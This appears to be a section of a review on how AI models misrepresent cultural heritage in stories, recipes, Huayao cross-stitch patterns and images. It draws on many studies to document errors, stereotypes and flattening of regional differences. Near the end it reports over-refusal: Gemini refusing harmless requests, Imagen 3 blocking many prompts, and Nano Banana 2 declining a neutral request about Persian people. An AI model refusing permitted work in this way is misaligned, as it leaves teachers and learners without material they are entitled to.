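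One study gave seven models questions with two possible answers, one local and one usually American. The models scored higher when the question was in English and named the country than when it was in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali without naming it. The difference was usually more than 10 percentage points, and for one small model in Bengali it reached 68. But the comparison changes both the language and whether the country is named, so a model may do badly in Bengali because it falls back on American answers or because it handles Bengali poorly.

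Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separated these explanations in a study of roughly 80 models and 13 languages. They asked questions about local culture, and others that needed no local knowledge, in both English and the local language. The second set shows how much a model loses simply by working in the language. Their measure is

knowledge gap = local-language advantage on cultural questions − local-language advantage on general questions.

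In Telugu and Nepali, the least-resourced languages in the study, the models did worse on both sets of questions, but much less so on questions about local culture. The averages on the study's ability scale were −0.27 for local culture and −1.22 for the other set, a gap of +0.95. The gap was positive in 98 percent of the combinations of model and language, so using the local language seems to help models retrieve local knowledge, while weak command of the language hides the benefit.

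This counts against the idea that English patterns override everything else. It doesn't refute the pumpkin example, because each cultural question in the later study named the country, and all the questions were multiple choice. The evidence for carry-over comes from experiments in the case of short questions put to models from 2024, but it is correlational for stories. Indian-language stories contained fewer cultural items and more mistakes than English ones, but the models' poor command of the languages could also explain this.

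### American plots

The digital culture researcher Jill Walker Rettberg expects the carry-over to affect the shape of stories as well as their details. In *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she describes searching in Norwegian for instructions on installing a dryer. Most of the results assumed a gas model, which Norwegian homes don't have, and she concluded that they were machine translations from elsewhere. *When the Robbers Came to Cardamom Town* is a Norwegian children's classic in which kind townspeople reform three hungry thieves. Rettberg fears that generated American-style stories, in which villains are punished, could similarly bury it in search results and chatbot answers. Her essay relies on examples and contains no measurements.

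Rettberg and Hermann Wigers later tested part of the idea. In early 2025 they had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. Most of the stories they read had the same plot, in which someone lives in or returns to a small town and solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organising a community event. The Norwegian stories also had fjords and forest spirits, and 20 of the 50 were titled "The Whispering Pines". The plot of the best-known Norwegian folktales is nearly the opposite. Their hero, Askeladden, leaves home, outwits his opponents and wins a princess and half the kingdom.

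This plot misrepresents heritage to learners because it presents every tradition as something that people have forgotten and one festival can restore. It is less clear that the plot is American. Rettberg and Wigers compare it to the American company Hallmark's television films, in which heroines often return to their home towns, but the generated stories contain almost no romance. They had no matching collection of human stories from each country, and they ask whether their prompt, which requested a "potential" story, caused some of the sameness. The stock words in the lighthouse study are rare in published English literature, which also suggests that part of the pattern comes from the models' development and not from American fiction.

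Whether such plots are displacing local ones depends on what people read and write. Rettberg and Wigers cite one relevant experiment, in which Indian participants wrote in a more Western way when they used AI suggestions. This supports the worry about AI's influence on writing, but not the specific claim about plots.

### What a short prompt leaves open

The request for a story about a wedding in Pune specifies the city but not the couple's religion, community, income or generation. A 1,000-word story needs some of these details, and the model fills them in with whatever its training has made likely.

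When a prompt names no place, models usually default to an English-speaking country. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, creative writing prompts with no cultural hints. They then compared the model's internal activity for each answer with typical patterns for 22 countries. The activity was closest to the United States pattern for about 33 percent of the answers and to the United Kingdom pattern for 27 percent.

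In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) found the same default in advice about social situations, such as what a host should do with a wrapped gift. They tested three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B, on 9,261 situations from 75 countries. When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched local norms 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the other countries. Naming the country cut the difference to between 7 and 9 points.

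Leaving the country out of the prompt is the cause with the most direct experimental support, because the researchers changed only the prompt and kept the model the same. When Veselovsky and colleagues put just the name of a local dish, city, currency or cultural object in front of a question, most of the disadvantage of not naming the country disappeared. But naming the country also made a model's stories slightly more alike and, according to an AI judge, more stereotyped. Adding "Pune" to a request for a story about a wedding may therefore replace a generic wedding with a clichéd one.

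Models can also make these errors because the prompt contains false details. When Arif and colleagues added a false statement about local custom to the prompt, the share of advice that matched the real custom fell from 58–75 percent to 16–43 percent. A teacher who misdescribes a ritual in a prompt will probably get a story that repeats the mistake.

### Do models have the knowledge?

Bhagat and colleagues turned the annotators' marks into a test called TALES-QA to find out whether the models made errors in their Indian stories because they lacked the relevant knowledge. GPT-4.1 wrote a question from each marked passage and the annotator's comment, and 61 people from the relevant regions or language communities checked and corrected the questions. The final set had 1,683 questions, 568 in English and 1,115 in 13 Indian languages. One question is where in Manipur the statue of Paona Brajabashi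 stands, because a story had put it in the wrong place.

The researchers gave the test to the six models that had written the stories. They also scored each model separately on the questions that came from its own mistakes.

| Model | English, all | English, own errors | Indian languages, all | Indian languages, own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 69.4% | 72.2% | 41.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72.2% | 71.2% | 57.6% | 63.0% |
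| Gemma 3 27B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 58.1% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4% | 75.7% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2% | 86.7% | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 78.0% | 74.1% | 72.2% |
| Average | 76.9% | 76.3% | 59.8% | 59.6% |

Bhagat and colleagues infer that most of the misrepresentations probably come from models failing to apply knowledge they have. If the models mainly lacked the knowledge, they should have done much worse on questions about their own errors. On average they did about as well, although Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped by 8 points in English.

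Guessing can explain only a little of this. True-or-false and multiple-choice questions make up 43 percent of the English set. Even if every multiple-choice question had just two options, random answers would score about 22 percent overall, and a model that scored 77 percent would have known about 71 percent of the answers. These formats make up only 28 percent of the Indian-language set, so guessing may account for a few points of the difference between the languages. The two sets also contain different questions, so that difference is a poor measure of language skill.

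A more serious problem is that questions can contain cues that a model doesn't have when it writes. One question asks which of three Odia dishes, *dalma*, *pakhala* (fermented rice) or *chhena poda*, people do not typically serve at wedding feasts. It names the dishes and the occasion, and it reveals that one of the dishes doesn't belong. A model writing about the feast has to come up with the menu itself, and nothing prompts it to check whether *pakhala* suits a wedding. Some questions don't test knowledge of a practice at all, such as one that asks which of two sentences about *kolam*, a South Indian floor drawing, is a cliché.

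A simpler explanation than a failure to apply knowledge is that the knowledge itself may be unreliable. If a model gives the right detail three times out of four in both answers and stories, it will score 75 percent on that detail in a test and get it wrong in a quarter of its stories, which are the ones annotators will mark. The published averages can't distinguish unreliable knowledge from firm knowledge that the model doesn't use. They do make complete ignorance an unlikely explanation for most of the English errors. In the Indian languages, where two answers in five were wrong, ignorance or poor command of the language could account for a larger share.

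Arif and colleagues ran a fairer test, using the same situations for choosing and for writing. With the country named, their three models picked the locally appropriate action from two options 76, 84 and 87 percent of the time, but gave appropriate advice in their own words only 58, 63 and 75 percent of the time. Guessing could explain most of this gap, rather than knowledge the models fail to use when writing, because a model that knows nothing still picks the right one of two options half the time. If *k* is the share of customs a model knows and it guesses the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which gives *k* = 51, 67 and 75 percent, close to the scores for written advice. The correction is rough, since models lean towards English-speaking norms when they don't know the local one, but it shows that multiple-choice results can exaggerate what a model knows.

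Stronger evidence comes from steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it writes. Khanuja and colleagues identified the internal signals typical of each country and amplified them. AI judges then compared steered text from Gemma-2-9B with text from a prompt that named the country. They found the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48 percent of comparisons and less faithful in 24 percent. The steered text also contained rarer details, which most likely came from knowledge already in the model, because the added signal was an average for a whole country. The benefit varied by country. The judges favored the steered text in 15 of 25 comparisons for India but in only 5 for Egypt, where they favored the prompted text in 11.

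Other studies have looked for knowledge inside models without altering the output. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) examined 18 open models and found cases where a detector could identify the right mythological figure from a model's internal numbers but the output didn't name it. *CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that models settle on the relevant culture later, and with more confusion, when they represent it poorly. These results are correlational, so a signal a detector can read may play no part in the model's answer.

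### Reasoning and newer models

Working through intermediate steps should help a model that has knowledge but doesn't use it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested this with units of measurement. The best models in each family identified the user's country about 80 percent of the time from one hint in a conversation, such as the name of a French shop, but they were much slower to switch to that country's units. Reasoning before answering improved the choice of units, and the gap closed in the strongest models when they were explicitly told to work out the user's background first. A story is harder because it contains hundreds of details and the model has no indication of which ones need checking. Reasoning also can't supply missing facts. *CultureScope* (2025) found that it may not help when a model knows too little about the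 culture.

Reasoning doesn't restore lost variety either. When Karouzos and colleagues turned off reasoning in Olmo 3, its creative writing became only slightly more varied, which suggests that most of the variety was lost during training.

Newer commercial models do better on direct questions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered most questions about local culture better in the local language than in English, while most of the other models did not. This removes one obstacle for teachers who write in a local language, though the study's 13 languages did not include Marathi. None of these studies had local readers mark stories by the newer models, so they can't show whether models that answer questions better also describe a wedding in Pune more accurately.

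## Recipes and craft instructions

Errors in a recipe may stay with a pupil longer than errors in a story, because the pupil makes the dish, serves it to someone and calls it by its name. Recipes and craft patterns also have many parts that can be wrong or missing: the materials, the steps and their order, the timing, the occasion, and the reasons for the method.

Because the steps depend on one another, small error rates add up. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes in different steps are independent, then a recipe of *n* steps is right throughout with probability *p*ⁿ. For 12 steps and *p* = 0.95,

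0.95¹² ≈ 0.54.

Nearly half of these recipes would contain a wrong step. The numbers are invented, and real mistakes aren't independent, since a recipe that mixes up two dishes will probably have several wrong steps. Even so, a model can get most details right and still write many faulty recipes.

A cook soon discovers some errors in an AI-generated recipe, such as a cooking time that is an hour too short for the beans. But cooking the dish doesn't reveal that the recipe has credited it to the wrong region or assigned it to the wrong festival.

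### What models know about dishes

The large food benchmarks test models on facts about dishes, not on the recipes they write. *WorldCuisines* (Winata, Hudi and colleagues, 2024) collected 2,414 dishes from Wikipedia and asked 18 models about photographs of some of them in 30 languages and dialects. Some questions were multiple choice with five options, and others were open-ended. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had the best average of the 18.

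| Question about the photograph | Five options | No options |
|---|---|---|
| What is this dish called? | 88% | 22% |
| The same, with a true hint about its place or cuisine | 92% | 38% |
| The same, with a misleading remark | 82% | 15% |
| Where does it come from? | 67% | 37% |

Guessing explains little of the difference between the columns, since a model would have to identify about 86 percent of the names without guessing to score 88 percent with five options. As in the test based on the Indian stories, the options probably help by showing the model the right answer, which a request for a recipe doesn't do. Some open answers may also have lost marks because of their wording.

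The misleading remarks were ordinary. In one example, the user mentions lunch at a Korean restaurant and then asks about a plate of eggs Benedict. Even with five options to choose from, GPT-4o got the origin of a third of the dishes wrong, so a worksheet that relied on its answers would often have credited a dish to the wrong people.

A benchmark built from Wikipedia, such as WorldCuisines, can itself flatten differences between dishes. For *The World Wide Recipe*, Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024) invited people to describe dishes from their own cultures, including the ingredients, occasion, utensils and usual drink. Their collection, World Wide Dishes, has 765 dishes from 106 countries, 462 of which they could not find in WorldCuisines. World Wide Dishes lists three Nigerian pottages separately, *adalu*, *úkwà* and *akìdì*, which a local contact confirmed are distinct dishes. WorldCuisines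 has ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for pottage, which is shared by many countries and illustrated with a potato and truffle dish. A model that answered "pottage" for all three Nigerian dishes could therefore get full marks. Magomere and colleagues also report that language models tended to score lower on African dishes than on those from other continents.

### Newer models and regional cuisines

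Models from 2025 and 2026 do much better when they can choose from a list. *CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 587 dishes from MeishiChina, a Chinese website where users post recipes with step-by-step photographs. The models had to match dishes, ingredients, instructions and pictures. With four options, GPT-5 scored 96.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 96.2 percent.

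The scores fell when the researchers showed the models a single pairing and asked whether it was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped to 72.5 percent, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 81.4 percent. Five people averaged about 87 percent on a sample of the questions. Guessing can't explain the drop, because a random answer is more likely to be right on a yes-or-no question than on one with four options. Teachers ask the same kind of yes-or-no question when they ask a chatbot whether a recipe uses the right ingredients. On one of the hardest tasks, matching photographs of the cooking steps to a list of ingredients, the reported accuracy was 58.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for random answers.

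Models also had trouble telling regional cuisines apart. Eight models were shown photographs of Chinese dishes or their preparation and chose the regional cuisine from four options. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, were right 56 percent of the time. Across a slightly larger group of models, average accuracy was 78 percent for Sichuan dishes, which are often red with chilli oil, but 19 percent for Anhui dishes, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The models confused neighbouring cuisines about as often as chance would predict, whereas a model with partial knowledge should make mostly that kind of mistake.

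Zeng and colleagues conclude that models have the knowledge but can't use it when they work from a picture. Their best evidence is that three models did better, scoring between 67 and 70 percent, when given only the name of the dish. But the fall from 97 to 56 percent exaggerates the failure, because the question is hard for people too. A majority vote of human judges matched the regional label only 69 percent of the time, 13 points above the best models.

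The result from names alone matters more for recipes, since a teacher usually types the name of a dish. Given only the name, a model would still assign about three dishes in ten to the wrong region. A model that assigns an Anhui dish to Sichuan may well add chilli to the recipe, though this is an inference, because the study didn't ask the models to write recipes.

### Substitutions

Adapting a recipe for another culture involves more than the changes teachers often need to make because a shop doesn't stock an ingredient or a pupil has an allergy. *Cultural Adaptation of Menus* (2024) lists Cao and colleagues' work on recipes among the first attempts at this kind of adaptation in language technology, and notes that earlier research on cultural awareness mostly covered social norms.

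The wording of a prompt can lead to mistakes. *Culinary Crossroads* (2025), which used small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, includes a set-up where the prompt asks for a Spanish version of a recipe that suits Spanish culture, cooking style and available ingredients. The prompt doesn't specify which ingredients must stay or who will eat the dish. Given a recipe for *harira*, a soup many Moroccans eat to break the Ramadan fast, a model could follow this prompt exactly and add ham, which is easy to buy in Spain and common in Spanish soups but forbidden to the Muslims who break their fast with harira.

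This example is hypothetical, and the benchmarks above give no rate for such mistakes, because they test names, origins, ingredients and steps but not religious rules. A model might well answer correctly that Muslims don't eat pork and still write the recipe, just as models made errors in the stories but could answer questions about those same errors. The fault is also hard for an outsider to see, because a soup recipe with ham in it still works.

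### One dish compared with a cook's account

In the following comparison, a teacher asks for a recipe for *adalu*, a Nigerian dish of beans and corn, and shows the result to a cook who grew up with it. Both the recipe and the cook's account are invented.

| Generated recipe | Cook's account | Type of difference |
|---|---|---|
| The title is "Nigerian pottage" | *Adalu* is one of several pottages, each with its own name | Flattening |
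| Dried corn goes in for the last five minutes | Dried corn goes in before the beans, because it takes longer to soften | Error |
| Smoked fish | Ground crayfish, though her sister uses smoked fish | Legitimate variation |
| Sunflower oil | Palm oil | Undecided |
| No mention of when people eat it | Her family has it on Saturday mornings | Omission |

The fish counts as a variation only because the cook happened to mention her sister. Judged against a single written recipe, it would have looked like an error. One source, even a good one, also can't show whether the oil is a variation or an error. It is a variation if other cooks use sunflower oil when they run out of palm oil, and an error if they say the dish is then no longer *adalu*.

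Pupils can't tell from a list of steps alone which changes are harmless. If they also know why the cook adds the corn early, they can safely add tinned corn at the end, because it is already soft. The generated recipe would have been correct on this point if it had specified tinned corn.

### Patterns for Huayao cross-stitch

For crafts, two studies of Huayao cross-stitch give detailed evidence from makers, but they tested pictures of patterns rather than written directions. The Huayao are a small group within the Yao people of Hunan, in southern China. The women stitch dense black-and-white patterns on their skirts, and one skirt can take up to two years. The Huayao had no script of their own, so the patterns also record their history. Families have buried many of the older skirts with their owners, and few pieces or written explanations survive.

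Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Erosion or Innovation?*, compared a standard image generator, SDXL 1.0, with a version they had fine-tuned on 152 pictures of Huayao patterns. In early trials, AI had often mistaken Huayao patterns for Japanese ones. Ten makers judged five designs from each version, showing a fish, a rat, a tiger, a dragon and a snake. The researchers turned each maker's remarks into scores of up to 5 and checked the scores with that maker.

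| What the makers judged | Standard generator | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Even balance of black and white | 0.74 | 4.56 |
| Small patterns nested inside larger ones | 0.00 | 4.42 |
| Recognisable, complete figures | 4.36 | 3.86 |
| Correct symbols | Almost 0 | 2.20 |

The standard generator could draw a good tiger, but without the smaller motifs that fill the body of a Huayao tiger. Fine-tuning added most of the missing style and slightly reduced clarity, but it improved the symbols much less. The makers can tell a motif with a meaning from a shape that merely resembles one, and a generator can learn little about that difference from 152 training pictures.

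An automatic measure did not detect this weakness. It compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures, and a lower number means they are more alike. Compared with a set of genuine patterns, the standard designs scored 307, the fine-tuned designs 120, and a second set of genuine patterns 119. But the genuine patterns used for the comparison were also among the 152 training pictures, which favours the fine-tuned version. The makers' scores are limited too, because none of the ten designs was a genuine pattern, so we cannot tell whether one would have scored 5. The makers also knew that a computer had produced everything they saw.

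Eight other makers discussed a larger set of fine-tuned designs. One admired a dragon but found its body too fat and the edges empty, and said she would correct both as she stitched. Another said she needed to see the picture in enough detail to follow it stitch by stitch. Without that detail, even an attractive picture can only suggest an idea for a skirt, and a learner couldn't work from it. An officially recognised master of the craft worried instead that the designs were already too good, and asked, "What is there left for us to create?"

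In *Toward a culturally situated perspective*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) went back to the community and had makers develop patterns with AI. Ten women first described their ideas aloud while researchers typed the prompts into systems such as ChatGPT-4o. Two months later, eight of them tried fine-tuned tools that could also start from a photograph or build up a design in layers, as the makers do.

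Checking against a list of correct motifs would miss some of the faults they found. A request for a dog produced a Chihuahua, which one maker called a foreign dog. Human figures appeared without Huayao clothes. Several women complained that the animals were stiff, and one explained that a mother pig should lower her head towards her piglets to show affection. When a maker gave the tools a half-finished pattern to continue, they produced parts that didn't fit together.

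The women then took some of the designs home to stitch. Nearly all of them added signature motifs, such as the stone flower, which is based on the round patches of moss on local rocks. They also removed lines that were impractical to sew. An experienced maker can therefore turn a faulty design into a Huayao pattern, but a beginner, or a class in another country, would probably copy the design as it is.

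### Variation within a practice

Cooks and craftspeople have always varied what they make. A family in Lagos can change its *adalu*, for example, and the UNESCO Convention recognises that communities constantly recreate their heritage. It may therefore seem unfair to call a language model's version wrong.

The Huayao makers have a fairly precise answer. They are free to depict the main figure of a pattern as they like, but the symbols that fill it follow rules. The master who worried about the quality of the designs also told Yuan and colleagues that there is no such thing as a Huayao-style tiger, since her ancestors stitched the tigers they saw in the mountains and she stitches the ones she sees on television. Another maker said that a wedding skirt must include the *dazi* flower. A generated tiger in an unfamiliar pose is therefore within the tradition, but a wedding skirt without that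 flower breaks one of the makers' own rules.

The tradition as a whole can change too, but the makers decide whether it does. In the 1970s, many of them adopted a simpler style influenced by Han Chinese line drawings, but by the 1990s they had returned to the older one. One woman said that a new pattern lasts if many people start to stitch it, but hardly matters if only one does. By this standard, a generated pattern could become traditional, but a lesson is wrong to present it as traditional before anyone has stitched it.

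The objection is stronger against tests that accept only one answer. The human judges in Zeng and colleagues' study often disagreed about which regional cuisine a dish belonged to, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible. The Italian and Thai recipes in that benchmark came from the same Chinese website and show how people in China cook those dishes, so a model could lose marks for a version that a cook in Italy would accept. The researchers removed 25 items with wrong cultural labels, including "Mexican bread", which Chinese bakeries make.

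It is also difficult to show that no practitioner would recognise a version. The two cross-stitch studies involved 18 and 10 women from a single community, and a maker in a neighbouring community might have accepted something they rejected. Asking several people which parts they would never change is likely to reveal more than asking one person for the correct recipe. The cook in the constructed example would probably have named the beans and corn at once, but had to think about the oil.

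## Images of dress, festivals and ritual objects

Some of the AI-written Indian stories avoided mistakes by leaving details out. This is harder in a picture. A picture of a meal has to show the people at the table, their clothes and what they eat with, while a recipe can omit who eats the dish and when.

A writer can say that brides often wear red, but a picture shows one bride in one colour, which a pupil may take for the rule. Pictures are also harder to correct. A teacher can cross out a wrong word on a worksheet, but usually has to replace a picture that shows the wrong drum.

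### Stated and unstated expectations

*CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between people's explicit and implicit expectations of a generated picture. If the prompt asks for a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding, the explicit expectations are the things it mentions, such as the bride, the groom and the vows. Implicit expectations cover what a person from the culture takes for granted, such as the sacred fire and the priest.

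The researchers had GPT-4o write short prompts about greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and important dates, based on an educational website called the Cultural Atlas. Three people from each country checked every prompt, and the researchers kept those that at least two approved. This left 983 prompts for ten countries: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. The researchers then asked four models from 2024 and 2025 for one image per prompt. Safety filters blocked 295 requests, leaving 3,637 images.

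Three annotators from the country in question rated each image, giving 10,911 ratings in total. They scored how well the image matched the prompt as 0, 0.5 or 1. For scores below 1, which made up 44 percent of the ratings, they also said which kind of expectation the image had missed.

| What the picture got wrong or left out | Share of ratings below 1 | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Only something the prompt stated | 50.3% | 22% |
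| Only something the prompt implied | 31.2% | 14% |
| Both | 17.9% | 8% |

Nayak and colleagues report failures to meet explicit expectations in 68 percent of the ratings below 1, and failures to meet implicit expectations in 49 percent of them. These are about 30 and 22 percent of all ratings.

OpenAI's GPT-Image had the best average match, at 0.85, followed by Google's Imagen 3 at 0.79. The downloadable models Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux 1.0-dev scored 0.66 and 0.63. Most of their errors concerned details stated in the prompt, while GPT-Image's errors were split about evenly between stated and unstated details. The difference may arise simply because a model that follows prompts better gets fewer stated details wrong.

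Annotators flagged between 10 and 16 percent of each model's images as stereotypical, most often for Japan and Iran. They saw only one image per prompt from each model, so they had little chance to notice the same costume recurring. Stereotyping is therefore probably more common than these figures suggest.

Generating the picture again rarely helps. When the researchers made four images per prompt with Flux, each set contained only about 1.5 effectively different pictures on average. They also looked at four images for each of 20 prompts that annotators had already criticised, and in every case at least three of the four had the same fault.

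| Prompt, shortened | Fault | Images with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors remove their shoes before entering a Hindu temple | People go in with their shoes on | 4 of 4 |
| A Chinese couple receive their parents' blessing | There are no parents | 4 of 4 |
| Chinese families share New Year dumplings | The food is *baozi*, a filled bun | 4 of 4 |
| Polish children float a Marzanna doll down a river to end winter | There is no doll | 4 of 4 |
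| Families cook rice for Pongal, a South Indian harvest festival | The fire is on top of the rice | 3 of 4 |

Any teacher could notice that the parents are missing, but one who had never heard of Marzanna might accept a picture of children by a river, and the burning rice could look like a ritual.

Annotators often disagreed about how well images matched the prompts. Their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this disagreement comes from recruiting people by nationality. One annotator objected to a picture of Sikh children in an Indian classroom, saying that Sikh girls don't wear turbans. Some do, and a Sikh annotator would be more likely to know that. Older annotators also gave lower scores, with an average of 0.68 among those over 45 and 0.75 among those under 25, so a panel of young annotators may be too lenient.

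Nayak and colleagues also compared the annotators' ratings with six automatic scores, using a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores order the images. For the match with the prompt, two human annotators correlated at 0.38. The best automatic scores, UnifiedReward and VIEScore, correlated with the annotators' ratings at 0.31 and 0.30, and CLIPScore, a widely used image-text alignment score, did consistently worse. The best scores came close to the agreement between two people only because that agreement was so low. VIEScore also generates explanations for its scores, which overlapped only partly with the annotators' reasons (2.19 out of 5, as rated by four AI judges).

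### Hungarian heritage

Annotators in Asia often complained of stereotypes, while those in Europe and South America struggled to find anything in the pictures that identified their country. Brigitta Iványi-Bitter, Tibor Bacsi and Szilárd Szakács looked for this lack of identifying detail in images of Hungarian heritage. Their study appears in *Homogenised Heritage*, a 2025 issue of the Budapest design journal *Disegno*.

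Researchers generated about 900 images of architecture, fine art and folk art from ten cultures, and reported results for eight. They used four models that are free to download: Stable Diffusion XL, two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and Flux Schnell. One prompt asked for "Kalotaszeg folk costume from Hungary, clothing, textile, realistic". People who knew the culture scored each image from 1 to 7 on three points: whether it belonged to that culture, whether it followed the style of the tradition, and how good it was technically. These raters had two pictures from search engines for comparison.

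The 87 Hungarian images averaged 4.22 for technical quality but only 1.92 for cultural fit. The cultural fit average is inconsistent with the averages for individual models, which range from 2.49 for Flux Schnell to 2.78 for Stable Diffusion XL, because an overall average can't be lower than every model's average. If the model averages are right, the gap between technical quality and cultural fit is about 1.6 points rather than 2.3.

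Images for the United States, France, Germany, Switzerland and Australia scored higher than those for Hungary, Bangladesh and Thailand. The difference was largest for style (0.64 standard deviations), and about as large for technical quality (0.47) as for cultural fit (0.43). The models may produce worse images of less-documented cultures in every respect, or the raters for those cultures may have been stricter. Each culture had only about three raters, and they agreed with each other even less than the annotators in the ten-country study did.

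The descriptions of the errors are more useful than the averages. Iványi-Bitter and colleagues found that requests for a Hungarian building produced a postcard view of some European old town. Embroidered flowers looked like folk art but followed a pattern common everywhere. Local words lost their specific meaning, so a request for a *guba*, a shaggy woollen coat, or a Miska jug, which is shaped like a man, produced a generic coat or jug. Costumes combined pieces from different centuries. A request for a named painting produced a work of about the right period with a different composition.

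These pictures erase regional differences, as does using a pan-Indian name for the floor art at a Kolkata wedding. The benchmark has the same problem. One of its prompts places the costume of Kalotaszeg in Hungary, but Kalotaszeg is a Hungarian-speaking region in Romania.

### Neighbours' clothes and festival clothes

Image generators also give one people the dress of another. In *Imagining the Far East* (2025), a participant who wanted a Japanese person got someone in *hanfu*, a Chinese style of dress, and another complained that the umbrellas in a Korean scene were "entirely Japanese". In *CuRe* (2025), a picture of Chuseok, the Korean harvest festival, had a Chinese hairstyle and red lanterns, and one viewer found nothing in it related to Chuseok. Gemini 2.0 Flash, used as a judge, described the dress and setting of the same picture as generally accurate. Evaluators in *Back to the Communities*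 (2025) saw Qazaq, Uzbek and Russian elements in a single outfit. These are individual cases and don't show how often image generators confuse neighbouring cultures.

AI-generated images can show a culture's traditional clothes accurately but on the wrong occasion. In one image, a Japanese mother playing with her children wore a kimono. The participant who had asked for the picture found this odd because mothers don't generally wear kimonos to the park.

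This second fault is easier to count. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) asked two models for pictures of people of 206 nationalities cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing football and working on a laptop. Traditional dress appeared in 31 percent of the pictures from OpenAI's 2023 model DALL-E 3 and 26 percent of those from Google's Nano Banana Pro, released in late 2025. For the Middle East and North Africa, the share across both models was 70 percent.

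Not all of these pictures are mistakes, because many men in the Gulf states do wear a long white robe to a café. Dressing people in clothes unsuitable for sport is a clearer mistake. The newer model did this in 18 percent of the jogging and football pictures (75 images), compared with 14 percent (56 images) for DALL-E 3, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Pyramids in the prompt

Some of these details come from a language model that rewrites the user's prompt before the image generator receives it. Several commercial systems do this, and people who use the ordinary website usually can't read the new version or turn the rewriting off. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, the last two in spring 2026.

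Researchers tested AI systems on 280 everyday subjects, such as a living room, first in English with no country named and then in local languages with a country or region named. The systems kept adding pyramids, sphinxes and hieroglyphs for Egypt, and sombreros and mariachi bands for Mexico. They also used clichés for European countries, adding chalets and fondue for Switzerland, and snow and birch trees for Finland even when the subject was advertising or politics. For the Swiss and Nordic settings, between 77 and 96 percent of the rewritten prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive words for that setting.

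Urman and colleagues tested whether the added words changed the pictures by giving original and rewritten prompts to two image models that have no rewriting step. Kangaroos were distinctive of the Australian pictures, and cobblestones and pubs of the British ones, only when the prompts had been rewritten. India was a partial exception. The models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, and the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. This is good evidence that the rewriting caused the changes, but the full experiment covered only the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India.

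When an image generator rewrites a prompt, it can also make a living practice look old. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) reproduces DALL-E 3's rewritten prompt for *pallanguzhi*, a South Indian board game. The system added a rustic table, a glowing brass lamp and an atmosphere of "nostalgia and serenity". The game would look like an antique to a pupil, although people still play it.

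The evidence that image generators depict poverty by default is weaker. Alsudais found traditional dress in 53 percent of the pictures for low-income countries, compared with 28 percent overall. But traditional dress is not a sign of poverty, and none of these studies counted run-down houses or bare feet.

Longer prompts can help if they supply missing details. Nayak and colleagues used a language model to add missing objects, relatives and settings to 200 of their worst prompts, and the average VIEScore rose from 7.3 to 8.4. They did not have people rate the new pictures, so the only evidence of improvement is a score that often differed from their annotators' ratings.

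### Diversity in the wrong century

Developers have also tried to make pictures of people more varied, and in one well-known case this falsified history. In February 2024, Google's Gemini app drew German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian people, and showed the founders of the United States with a range of ethnicities. In a history lesson, the picture of the soldiers would hide the racism of the state they served. Google stopped the app from generating images of people within weeks of launching the feature.

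Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained in a company blog post that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had become too cautious and refused harmless requests. The first fault resembles the one in the Egyptian pyramids example, where a general pattern was also applied without regard to the scene.

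Google restored the generation of images of people in August 2024 with Imagen 3, at first for paying users, but still excluded images of minors. There is a good reason for this rule, but it makes heritage material harder to illustrate, because children are often the ones learning the tradition. In the ten-country study, Imagen 3 blocked 290 of the 983 prompts, mainly because of its rules on depicting children.

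At least one newer Google model still refuses many requests. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of social stereotypes, reports that Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21 percent of requests, with higher rates for those about race (44 percent) and religion (30 percent). The model refused all three attempts at a neutral prompt about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people, which would leave a class studying Iran without that image. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned nothing for only 0.3 percent of requests. There is no evidence that the 2024 episode caused Nano Banana 2's refusals.

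### Newer models and generated video

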